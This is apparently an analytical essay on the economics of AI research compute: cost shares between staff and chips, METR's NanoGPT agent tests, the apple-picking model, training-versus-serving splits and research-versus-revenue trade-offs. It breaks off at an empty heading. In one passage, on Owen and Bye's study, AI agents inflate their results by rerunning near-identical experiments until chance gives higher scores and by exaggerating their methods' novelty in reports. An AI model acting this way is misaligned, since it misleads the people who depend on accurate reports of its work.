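Clark and colleagues report that, less than two years after Google's $2.7 billion deal to bring Shazeer back, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. 华尔街见闻 reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes steps in to move compute to projects he considers important. It also reports that Demis Hassabis had long complained of too little compute for his projects, and that this contributed to his decision to step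 down as DeepMind's chief executive.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI set compute budgets at quarterly meetings, between which researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune's sources said that the team never received anything close to that amount and that leaders routinely refused its flex requests. OpenAI never told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent each year or 5 per cent a year for four years.

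OpenAI's research also competes with its products for chips. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research. Using a chip for research then costs OpenAI the revenue it would have earned by using the chip to serve customers, which may be well above the chip's rent.

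None of these cases proves that a developer allocated its compute badly. Any company with a fixed stock of chips has to refuse some requests, and a well-run one refuses those that would add least. The project Google favoured over Shazeer's may have been better. The Superalignment case is even less informative, because the team's work was meant to make AI safer, and a developer that cared only about algorithmic efficiency might have refused the same requests.

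The cases do show that managers, not prices, decide which team gets the next chip. If managers favour senior or persuasive colleagues, a chip will add more to R in some teams than in others, and the company will get less research than its inputs could produce. This could slow progress a lot, but it need not make cost shares misleading. Suppose internal politics wastes half of all experimental compute. If R is a Cobb–Douglas function, its elasticity with respect to compute stays the same, and so does the cheapest mix of chips and people. Cost shares become misleading when politics moves the company away from that mix, for example because powerful team leaders can get more staff more easily than more compute.

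Shazeer's departure also shows why spending on labour and compute can be hard to separate. If researchers choose employers partly for the compute they can use, a developer may give a team more chips than its experiments justify to keep its researchers. Some spending recorded as compute would then, in effect, be part of researchers' pay.

### The ninefold gap

The most specific challenge to cost minimisation came from a reader of Whitfill and Wu's early version online. The reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply output by only 1.18. These multipliers correspond to elasticities of

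log₂(1.5) = 0.58 for researchers and log₂(1.18) = 0.24 for compute.

The ratio between them is about 2.5, so a cost-minimising developer would spend about $2.50 on researchers for every dollar on research compute. The reader guessed that Anthropic spent about 28 cents, roughly a ninth as much. Given that gap, the reader thought it more likely that one of the model's assumptions was wrong than that σ took either of the extreme values Whitfill and Wu had estimated.

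The reply accepted the general point that costs might rise faster than headcount when a company hires quickly, or more slowly than the number of chips when it gets bulk discounts. If these effects changed over time, they would bias the estimate of σ. The reply suggested adding earlier staff numbers to the regression to correct for some of this bias. It also cited better spending figures from a press report, which said OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That is 70 cents on staff per dollar of compute, which cuts the gap to 3.5.

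The gap can be made much larger or smaller with other plausible spending figures.

| Basis | Spending on labour per dollar of research compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2025, without stock pay | $0.07 to $0.13 | 19 to 35 |
| The reader's guess for Anthropic | $0.28 | 9 |
| OpenAI in 2025, with stock pay | $0.35 to $0.64 | 4 to 7 |
| OpenAI in 2024, from the press report | $0.70 | 3.5 |

These figures are all rough. The 70-cent figure, for example, includes all salaries as research pay, but only the part of OpenAI's research compute that the company charged to its 2024 accounts.

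The elasticities are even less certain, since the reader put a question mark after both multipliers. Others who follow the field closely have made quite different guesses. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the exponent is 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. A developer with those elasticities should spend $1.22 on labour per dollar of compute. The gap between that ratio and OpenAI's 2025 spending, including stock pay, is only 1.9 to 3.5.

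Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast if a developer's staff did everything four times as fast. That implies an elasticity of AI progress to labour speed of about 0.40. The elasticity to headcount is probably lower, because extra people have to coordinate and sometimes duplicate each other's work.

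A researcher on Google's Gemini team told Inference Magazine that the programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute. This implies an elasticity to compute of 0.70, close to the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill infer from OpenAI's budget. If the elasticity to labour is the remaining 0.30, research output is highest when a developer spends 43 cents on labour for every dollar on compute. That is within the range for OpenAI in 2025 when stock pay is included, so its spending would be consistent with maximising research output. However, the remark was offhand and referred to all of the programme's compute, including compute for training.

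The ninefold gap is weak evidence that developers misallocate their budgets, because it depends on multipliers that nobody has measured. It is more useful for estimating how large the frictions would have to be to explain it. If hiring costs were the only cause, the last researcher would have to cost Anthropic about nine times the average researcher's pay. With bulk discounts alone, the last chip would have to cost about a ninth of the average price. Neither seems likely, but a combination could explain the gap more easily, especially if the accounts leave out stock pay, or if Anthropic bought some of its research chips early to have them ready for customers or future AI researchers.

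### What spending says about beliefs

Cunningham and colleagues make the weaker claim that, even if developers don't minimise costs, cost shares still reflect what a company believes about its marginal products. This is reasonable, since a developer that spends two thirds of its research budget on compute presumably doesn't think compute is nearly useless. Its leaders' beliefs are also informative, because they see the results of thousands of experiments that outsiders don't.

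The "revealed-preference bound" sets an upper or lower limit on the elasticity only if we know whether the developer overrates or underrates compute. Its compute share will be above the true elasticity if it overrates compute and below if it underrates it, and its accounts would look equally sensible in both cases.

Even this weaker claim depends on the assumptions about prices and adjustment. A company that can't get more chips spends less on them than it would like, so its budget reflects the shortage as well as its beliefs. A large company may also have no single belief. At Google, Shazeer and the people who cut his team's allocation evidently disagreed about where compute would be most useful.

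People can also be badly wrong about their own productivity. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced open-source programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had in fact made them about 20 per cent slower. Kwa, who cites the result, attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI and does not expect it to apply to Anthropic's staff in the same way. Still, the programmers were judging their own work on tasks they had just finished, which is much easier than a manager's task of estimating what another thousand chips would add to next year's research.

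Kwa's own work shows how the assumption can affect an estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. If coding originally took half of a researcher's time, and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb–Douglas model implies that each researcher's output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The model assumes that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, which Kwa calls "somewhat dubious" because convenience, fun and company policy also affect what people do. He reports that colleagues at METR now generate plenty of code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. If half of the extra code at Anthropic were worthless for research, useful code would have risen by a factor of 4.5 and the estimate would fall to about 2.1.

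Past spending is least informative about the value of using AI systems as researchers, the input that matters most for forecasts. A developer that has bought chips and hired researchers for ten years has had time to learn roughly what each adds. It has had perhaps two years to learn what AI systems add as researchers, and those systems have changed every few months, so its spending on them is probably partly experimental.

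### Testing the assumption

Cunningham and colleagues propose asking a developer's research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The answers would give rough elasticities, which economists could compare with what the company spends.

Suppose managers answer 1.3, 1.4 and 1.9. The elasticities are then about 0.38 for researchers and 0.49 for compute, so the company should spend about 78 cents on researchers for every dollar it spends on compute. If it spends only 40 cents, either something prevents it from hiring or its leaders disagree with its managers.

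The answers also suggest whether σ is above or below 1. In a CES function, doubling both inputs multiplies progress by the product of the two separate effects when σ is 1, by more when σ is below 1, and by less when σ is above 1. Here the product is 1.82, which is less than the 1.9 given for doubling both, so these managers would regard researchers and compute as complements. But the difference is small, and an answer of 1.8 instead of 1.9 would reverse the conclusion.

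A survey of this kind is cheap and avoids the problems with prices and contracts. But it still relies on the beliefs of people with an interest in the answer. A manager who wants more chips has a reason to say the team lacks them. Asking managers about other teams as well as their own might reveal some of this bias.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute to directly measure how each affects research output, but they acknowledge that this would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper and easier, since a developer can add AI researchers to a team in minutes, but it would not show whether the developer employs the right number of people.

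A simpler design would be enough to test only whether a developer minimises costs. The developer could give some randomly chosen teams an extra $1 million of compute and others an extra $1 million of staff time, both valued at marginal cost. If the developer already has the cheapest mix, the two groups should gain equally. A clear difference would show which input it should buy more of, whatever the value of σ. The trial would have to last long enough for new staff to become useful, and it would miss any benefit that one team's discoveries bring to others.

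Developers could also test the value of extra compute when teams request more than leaders can grant. Leaders could approve the clearly strong requests, refuse the clearly weak ones and choose at random among the rest. Within that randomised group, comparing the teams that got the compute with those that didn't would show how much a little more compute adds to research output at the current cutoff. Doing the same with requests for staff would let developers compare the benefit of extra compute with that of extra staff.

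## The return on compute spent running AI researchers

Developers' budgets are little guide to the return on running AI researchers. A more direct way to measure it is to give AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks on their own, a sum of money for research and compare their results with what people would achieve with the same sum. Agents often do well at first and then stop finding improvements. How much inference compute is worth buying for research depends largely on how soon they stop.

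### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. An agent is like a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. People pick more slowly but can reach every apple. Suppose a share q of the apples is within the agent's reach, and people and agents find unpicked apples at rates r_H and r_A per dollar. After a developer spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples still on the tree is

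q·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−q)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

The term with q covers the low apples, which both people and agents look for, and the other term covers the high apples, which only people can find.

Suppose q is 0.5 and, for each $1 million, r_H is 0.1 and r_A is 1. A developer that spends $6.9 million on either people or agents finds half of the improvements. If it doubles its spending, people find 75 per cent but agents still find only half, because the additional agents look for the same improvements as the first ones.

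The cheapest plan is to pay for agents until another dollar finds as many apples when spent on people, and then to switch. The switch comes at

x_A = (1/r_A)·ln[q·(r_A − r_H) / ((1−q)·r_H)]

which is $2.2 million in this example. By then the agents have found 44 per cent of the improvements. Another $2.2 million would find 5 per cent more if the developer spent it on agents and 11 per cent more if it spent it on people. The total budget doesn't appear in the formula, so once a developer has passed the switching point, it should spend any extra money on people.

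Cunningham and Shetty also connect the model to the growth equation by making algorithmic efficiency, A, proportional to [ln(1/share of apples left)]^(1/β). People's work adds r_H·x_H to that logarithm, with no upper limit, while agents can add at most ln(1/(1−q)). One generation of agents is therefore worth a fixed amount of human effort, $6.9 million here, however long people have already worked on the algorithm. After $100 million of human work, the agents' contribution is equivalent to a 7 per cent increase in total effort so far.

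Cunningham and Shetty put this amount at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another, for real agents working on frontier algorithms in March 2026. Both estimates are for a single optimisation problem, and a developer with many algorithms to improve could get the gain on each one.

In Tadepalli's model, a fixed amount of AI labour raises research output every year, whereas here the same agents make one large contribution and then add almost nothing until a stronger AI model can make harder improvements. If that is right, a developer should use most of its research inference compute soon after each new AI model arrives. Cunningham and Shetty expect actual progress to look smoother, because developers release models often, keep improving the software that agents work with, and make discoveries that create new easy improvements.

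The model defines a low apple as whatever an agent can find, so it can't predict where agents will stall. It also leaves out experimental compute and people who use AI as an assistant.

### What agents achieved on NanoGPT

In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure based on this idea, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. In the example it is $6.9 million, well above the $2.2 million at which the developer should switch to people. METR also defines a cost saving, which is a closer measure of what agents are worth. People would need $5.9 million to match what the agents find for $2.2 million, so the saving is $3.7 million.

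METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate what an improvement costs in human labour, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. They had spent 142 hours on changes that together gained 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours per 1 per cent. METR also had an AI model read the code behind each record and estimate the effort. After METR corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate, the result was 16 hours per 1 per cent. At $150 an hour, a 1 per cent improvement costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

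That is probably too low. One contestant estimated that he spent another 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, this is 28 hours each, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average.

The human effort needed for a 1 per cent gain hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the growth equation, β was close to zero over that range, which means ideas weren't getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

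METR then ran six AI models as agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each had up to $10,000 and five days, with constant access to 32 H100s. Because training times vary by chance, METR re-ran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have found no improvement. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 per cent faster.

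A horizon depends on the assumed cost of human work, so it is not in itself the point where an agent stalls. But METR calculated horizons for three human costs, and dividing each horizon by the cost per 1 per cent gives the speed-up the agent had reached at that horizon.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Speed-up by then | Horizon, GPT-5.5 | Speed-up by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
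| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing between $2,300 and $9,400. Both agents evidently levelled off in the low thousands of dollars, as the apple-picking model predicts.

In most runs, 10 to 30 per cent of the money went on running the AI model, and the rest went on compute for experiments. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, since agents with 32 idle chips had little reason to choose experiments carefully. A less wasteful setup would cut the cost but probably wouldn't raise the maximum speed-up.

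The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of how training data reaches the chips, which the agent found by timing the steps of a run. But he called most of the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs", and he rejected some changes that helped only at the exact loss the contest specifies.

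Opus 4.8's usable gain was thus about 0.9 per cent, which people would have produced for about $2,250 at METR's estimate. But a frontier developer's own researchers cost far more than $150 an hour. The average OpenAI employee cost about $2.1 million in 2025, including stock, or about $1,070 an hour. If researchers who cost that much worked no faster than the speedrun's contestants, the same gain would cost about $15,000, and the $10,000 agent would be cheaper.

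### How far the result generalises

METR ran each model once, so its error bands cover random variation in training times but not variation between attempts by the same model. The ranking of Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5 could easily be luck.

The starting point also affects the results. By April 2026, as METR (2026) notes in an earlier study of the speedrun, contestants had credited four recent records to AI agents, so some of the easier improvements had already been found. Starting from a much older record would have avoided this, but when METR tried that earlier, it found that the models had memorized later improvements from their training data.

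Anthropic gives each new model a similar task, speeding up code that trains a small AI model, but the starting code is much less optimised. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The gap between 52-fold and 1.5 per cent is about what one would expect, given that people had already spent two years improving the code in the other task.

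Contestants in the speedrun also learn within two minutes whether a change works. At the frontier, testing a change to a model's initial training can cost millions of dollars, and Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find fewer improvements to initial training than to things that are cheap to test, such as prompts for a finished model. Gundlach adds in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that gains from new algorithms tend to grow with the size of the model. A contest with a small fixed model can't show which of the agents' changes would matter most in a large one.

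The dollar figures are also becoming outdated. The Decoder pointed out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. GPT-5 produced no gain and GPT-5.5 produced a gain of about 1 per cent, which suggests that newer models would have longer horizons.

### More AI researchers or better ones

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return from a developer's budget instead. They write AI labour as

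X = K·C^γ

where K is research inference compute, C is the capability of the model, and γ is how much a better model is worth compared with running more copies. If C rises by 1 per cent, AI labour rises by γ per cent. If the developer minimises its costs, 1 per cent more AI labour raises research output, R, by S_K per cent, where S_K is the fraction of research spending that goes to inference. The elasticity of R with respect to capability is therefore γ·S_K.

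By the same reasoning, the elasticity of R with respect to research inference compute is S_K. A developer that spends 5 per cent of its research budget on inference would get about 0.5 per cent more research from 10 per cent more inference compute. But the formula can't show whether the developer should buy more, because it assumes the developer already buys the right amount. That assumption seems doubtful for a company like OpenAI, where coding inference grew 100-fold as a share of research compute in six months.

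To set a value for γ, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. C is e raised to the power of this score, so a one-point rise, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, multiplies C by about 2.7. They take γ to be between 0.15 and 0.3, which means that switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 adds as much AI labour as increasing inference compute by 16 to 35 per cent.

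If inference takes 10 per cent of research spending, one more point on the index raises research output by 1.5 to 3 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration would need 15 per cent. Even with γ at 0.3, inference would have to take half of all research spending to reach 15 per cent.

The range for γ combines two studies of different tasks and model generations. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 how far extra inference compute can substitute for extra training compute. Later work by Epoch AI estimated that a tenfold increase in training compute raises the index by about 15 points. Together they imply that training a model with ten times as much compute is equivalent to using between 9 and 90 times as much inference compute, which is a very wide range for a developer choosing between the two.

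The 2023 study also came before agents that work for days. If developers have since learned to get more from extra inference, the true γ is lower. But γ may be higher for hard research problems, which weak models can't solve however many copies a developer runs. The formula implies that enough copies of GPT-5 could match Opus 4.8, yet in METR's runs GPT-5 found nothing with a budget of up to $10,000, while Opus 4.8 made real progress after spending $120. This suggests that γ isn't constant and rises steeply once a weaker model has found everything it can.

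### What researchers report

Many AI researchers believe AI already makes them far more productive. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, academics, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. METR had expected such a gap, because people also use AI for low-value work they would otherwise skip.

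These are self-reports from an unrepresentative group, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew that programmers in an earlier trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, reported the smallest gains. METR also investigated seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two questions. It could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

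Anthropic's staff report a larger gain. In March 2026, 130 members of its research teams answered a poll about Claude Mythos Preview, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most low-value extra work. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower. It calls the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

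The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical report on the model, also describes a smaller survey. Only 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its supporting software.

OpenAI measures the use of AI more than its results. According to The Decoder, the number of tokens produced per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. Producing tokens takes compute, so the increase shows that OpenAI is using more AI labour, but it doesn't measure what the company gets in return.

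Randomised trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. When METR (2026) repeated its experiment with programmers, some were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those. METR concluded that its estimate was probably a poor guide to the real effect.

### Why faster coding speeds up research less

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. If every project needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, the researcher completes 1.8 times as many projects. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would complete only twice as many. Kwa's estimate from the same numbers is higher, at 2.8, because in his model, extra code can make up for some of the other work.

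Coding can also be much less than half of the job. One speedrun record took 25 hours. The contestant spent about 20 of them exploring ideas that mostly failed and 3 to 5 tuning the one that worked. The code for another record was a single line. An AI system that only wrote code would have saved these contestants almost no time.

Extra code and ideas also create work for others. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its employees now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. In that situation, running more AI researchers mostly adds to the backlog, unless they can also review code and choose which ideas to test.

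### Tests on whole research projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on both engineering and judgement. Agents received the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper, six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and that paper's authors graded the result. In both cases studied, the agents did all of the engineering without help but made little progress on the question, and the authors rejected the work. Two papers are a small sample, and graders who have already answered a question themselves may be hard on a different approach, but that would not fully explain the agents' failure to make substantial progress.

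In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could match a specific human discovery, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of chip time, which would cost about $7,000 at March 2026 rental prices. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced the discovery. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

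Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and by exaggerating in their reports how new and useful their methods were. A developer would have to pay people to check every claim, which adds to the cost of each AI researcher. Newer models that had probably seen the paper also fell short of the human result, so these agents struggled both to find an idea and to carry it out.

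Agents have done much better on at least one open problem. Anthropic asked a group of them to use a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential they closed. Two people closed 23 per cent in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Two researchers' time for a week would cost $12,000 at METR's wage, so the agents achieved over four times as much for perhaps one and a half times the money. However, people had chosen the problem and designed the score, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

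A clear score evidently helps agents but isn't enough, since the agents that Owen and Bye tested also had one. Agents do worse without a score. In one of METR's November tests, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI models' judgement appears to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had chosen a wrong direction while working with Claude, and had various models suggest the next step. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. When the researcher had chosen well, however, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

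Such results are hard to combine into one estimate because Anthropic has not published its list of 378 kinds of research task. Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each from 0 to 5, but the ratings are its own judgements.

### Gains for a whole company

The strongest evidence that AI researchers are already worth running comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no strong diminishing returns.

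If AI caused the whole doubling, and Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive, the elasticity of progress with respect to labour would be 0.5. That is close to several guesses by people who follow the field. But METR acknowledges that much of the evidence it saw has more than one plausible interpretation, and outsiders can't check it.

A doubling is consistent with the apple-picking model. Anthropic's researchers work alongside its agents and supply the judgement that the agents lack, and every few months a new AI model can find improvements that the previous one couldn't. A developer in that position could see steady gains even if each generation of agents soon ran out of easy improvements.

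The doubling is also the total effect of Anthropic's spending on AI researchers. The next dollar could add much less, particularly late in a model's life, when its agents have already found most of what they can.

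## What a profit-maximising developer does with its compute

A developer that cared only about research output, R, would use a chip for research whenever doing so increased R at all, but a profit-maximising developer has to weigh that increase against lost sales. Even without a research programme, it would have to split its compute between training a model and running it.

### Training and serving one model

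Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training data. Running the finished model takes about two per parameter for each token. A smaller model therefore takes less compute to run, and a developer can partly make up for its size by training it on more data.

Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 study for Epoch AI measured several trade-offs between training compute and compute per use. A smaller model trained on more data could match a larger one with a fifth of the compute per use, but it needed 16 times as much training compute. Pruning, which removes the least important connections from a trained model and then retrains it, cut compute per use tenfold but required about five times the training compute. Repeated sampling reduces training compute but increases compute per use, because the developer runs a weaker model many times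 and keeps the best answer. To match AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 30 times as much compute per problem.

Whether a developer should use more compute for training to save compute on serving, or the reverse, depends on how much customers use the model. Using 16 times as much training compute to get a smaller model is worthwhile only if serving the larger model would take more than about 19 times the compute used to train it.

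Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024) gives a rule for dividing compute between the two. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving customers. If ten times as much training compute would let it serve the same customers equally well with a tenth of the serving compute, it could use 10 units for each and cut its total from 101 units to 20.

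The rule also covers other rates of exchange. Suppose that v per cent more training compute, T, lets the developer cut serving compute, S, by u per cent. The change costs vT and saves uS. At the cheapest split the two are equal, so training's share of the total is

T/(T+S) = u/(u+v)

| Exchange | Serving compute | Training compute | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | 5 times less | 16 times more | 37% |
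| Pruning | 10 times less | 5 times more | 59% |
| Repeated sampling, AlphaCode | 30 times more | 10 times less | 60% |
| Repeated sampling with cheap automatic checks | 1 million times more | 1,000 times less | 67% |

The shares in the table assume that each exchange rate holds at the developer's current position, although Villalobos and Atkinson measured the rates over wide ranges. Epoch AI expected spending on training and inference to be similar because none of these rates gives either a much larger share.

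Under this rule, higher demand also justifies a larger training run, even if the developer does not want a more capable model. If training compute trades one for one against compute per request, a hundredfold rise in customers' requests should raise training compute and total serving compute tenfold each, with each request using a tenth as much compute as before.

OpenAI's spending neither confirms nor refutes the rule. In 2024, final training runs made up 17 per cent of its combined spending on those runs and serving. That split would minimise total cost only if using ten times more training compute cut serving compute by just 37 per cent. If all of OpenAI's research and development compute counts as training, the share rises to 68 per cent. But much of that compute went on experiments that also help later models, and the rule does not account for such experiments.

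Epoch AI lists other reasons the split might not be even. Developers may already have used up the known ways to save on serving. Compute also gets cheaper over time, which favours serving because serving comes later. And no developer knows in advance how many customers a model will attract.

The rule also assumes that the developer wants to keep serving costs down, but customers who pay by the token bear those costs. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) models competing providers and finds that they can profit from spending extra compute on a query even when it adds little to the answer. Such a provider has less reason to train a model that is cheap to run.

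### How good a model is worth training

Splitting compute well keeps down the cost of a given level of performance, but it doesn't tell a developer what level to aim for. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, study that choice for a developer with a monopoly. It chooses the number of parameters, n, the number of training tokens, d, and the number of tokens to sell, t. With exponents close to those that researchers have measured, the quality of the model is

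q = min(a·n^0.3, b·d^0.3)

so more parameters help only if the training data grow too. The constants a and b measure how efficiently the training method uses parameters and data.

Each customer pays for the model only if its quality exceeds a personal threshold. Someone who wants recipes has a low threshold, and someone who wants contracts checked has a high one. As quality rises and passes more thresholds, the developer can charge more:

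price per token = ω·(q^θ − 1)/θ − δ·t

Here ω measures how strongly the price responds to quality, and δ measures how far the price must fall to sell more tokens. The parameter θ, the negative of the paper's γ, describes how the thresholds are spread. At θ = 1, each extra unit of quality wins as many customers as the one before. At θ = 0, where the fraction becomes ln q, each doubling of quality wins the same number of customers. The developer's profit is its revenue minus the cost of compute, (6nd + 2nt)/E, where E is the number of operations a dollar buys.

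When training data are plentiful, the cost of compute limits model quality. For this compute-bound case, Hao and Merrill prove that if a dollar buys twice as many operations, the most profitable level of training spending rises at most twofold when θ is 0 and at most 3.6-fold when θ is 1. Spending can rise even though each operation costs less, because the developer can charge more for every token from a better model.

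Better algorithms can raise or lower training spending. If the model learns more from each token of data, a larger model becomes worthwhile and the limit on spending rises. The limit falls if each parameter does more, because a smaller model is then enough.

In the data-bound case, the developer has already used all the data it can get, an amount D. If parameters and data have the same exponent, the profit-maximising training spend is proportional to D²/E, where E is chip efficiency. Doubling the data quadruples this spend, but doubling chip efficiency halves it, because the developer has no use for more operations. A real developer could use spare compute to generate synthetic data, which would relax the data limit.

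Hao and Merrill compare the compute-bound limits with Epoch AI's estimates that each year training compute grows fivefold, operations per dollar 1.37-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Their formulas cap annual growth in the most profitable level of spending at 4.1-fold when θ = 0 and 8.6-fold when θ = 1 (the paper gives 7.59, an arithmetic error). They conclude that current growth could be profitable if θ is at least about 0.77, meaning that demand rises almost in proportion to quality.

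This conclusion depends on two questionable conversions. First, the limits apply to dollars, but the fivefold figure counts operations, so the growth to compare with the limits is about 3.65-fold. Second, and more importantly, Hao and Merrill represent a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency by multiplying both a and b by √3. Because quality depends on n and d only to the power 0.3, this would cut the compute needed for a given quality 39-fold. If algorithmic efficiency rises only threefold, the limit at θ = 1 is about 2.9-fold a year, and actual spending grows faster than the model allows for any θ from 0 to 1.

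Developers therefore seem to spend more on training than a monopolist's sales of a single AI model would justify. This needn't be a mistake, since the economic model leaves out competitors and what a developer learns for its next AI model. It also rules out demand that rises more than proportionally with quality, which some people in the industry expect.

### Research against sales

Research brings in little money now and may bring in a lot later, so a developer has to compare revenue at different dates. Anthropic's prospectus, which Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. If the pool is fixed, profit is highest when

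marginal revenue from serving now = discounted marginal value of research

where the right-hand side is the extra future profit from one more unit of research compute, converted to its value today. If the left side were larger, the developer could gain by moving a chip from research to customers.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses r for research and s for customers. Its revenue, in millions of dollars, is 12s − 0.06s², which means each extra unit sold earns less than the one before. Research is worth 80√r in today's money. The marginal values are 12 − 0.12s and 40/√r. Since s is 100 − r, the first of these equals 0.12r, and profit is highest when

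0.12r = 40/√r

which gives an r of about 48. The last unit then adds about $5.8 million in either use. If research pays off after two years and the developer discounts future profit at 15 per cent a year, that last unit of research has to bring in $7.6 million when it pays off.

Now suppose AI becomes more capable.

| Case | Research (r) | Customers (s) | Research as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
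| Starting point | 48 | 52 | 69% |
| Research value doubles | 76 | 24 | 87% |
| Revenue doubles | 30 | 70 | 55% |
| Both double | 48 | 52 | 69% |
| Developer maximises research only | 100 | 0 | 100% |

If better AI doubles only the value of research, the developer moves 28 units of compute from customers to research. If revenue doubles as well, the extra value of research matches the extra value of sales, and r returns to 48. Better AI shifts compute from customers to research only when it raises the value of research more than it raises the value of sales.

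More generally, if the value of research rises m times as much as revenue does, r becomes 48·m^(2/3). At m = 3, the developer stops serving customers. An outsider who knows only that AI has become twice as useful to researchers can't tell whether the developer will do more research, because the same improvement may also have doubled what customers will pay.

The two values are also unlikely to diverge for long. Most of the value of research to a company comes from future sales, so anything that permanently raises sales tends to make research more valuable too. The value of research would rise faster if AI became especially good at tasks that matter inside a laboratory but that few customers pay for, such as designing training methods. Better general coding ability, which helps both, might not change how the company splits its compute.

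At the starting point, a profit-maximising developer gives up almost a third of the research its chips could produce, but gets about $1,016 million in total value from them. A research-maximising developer gets $800 million, all from research.

### When compute can be rented

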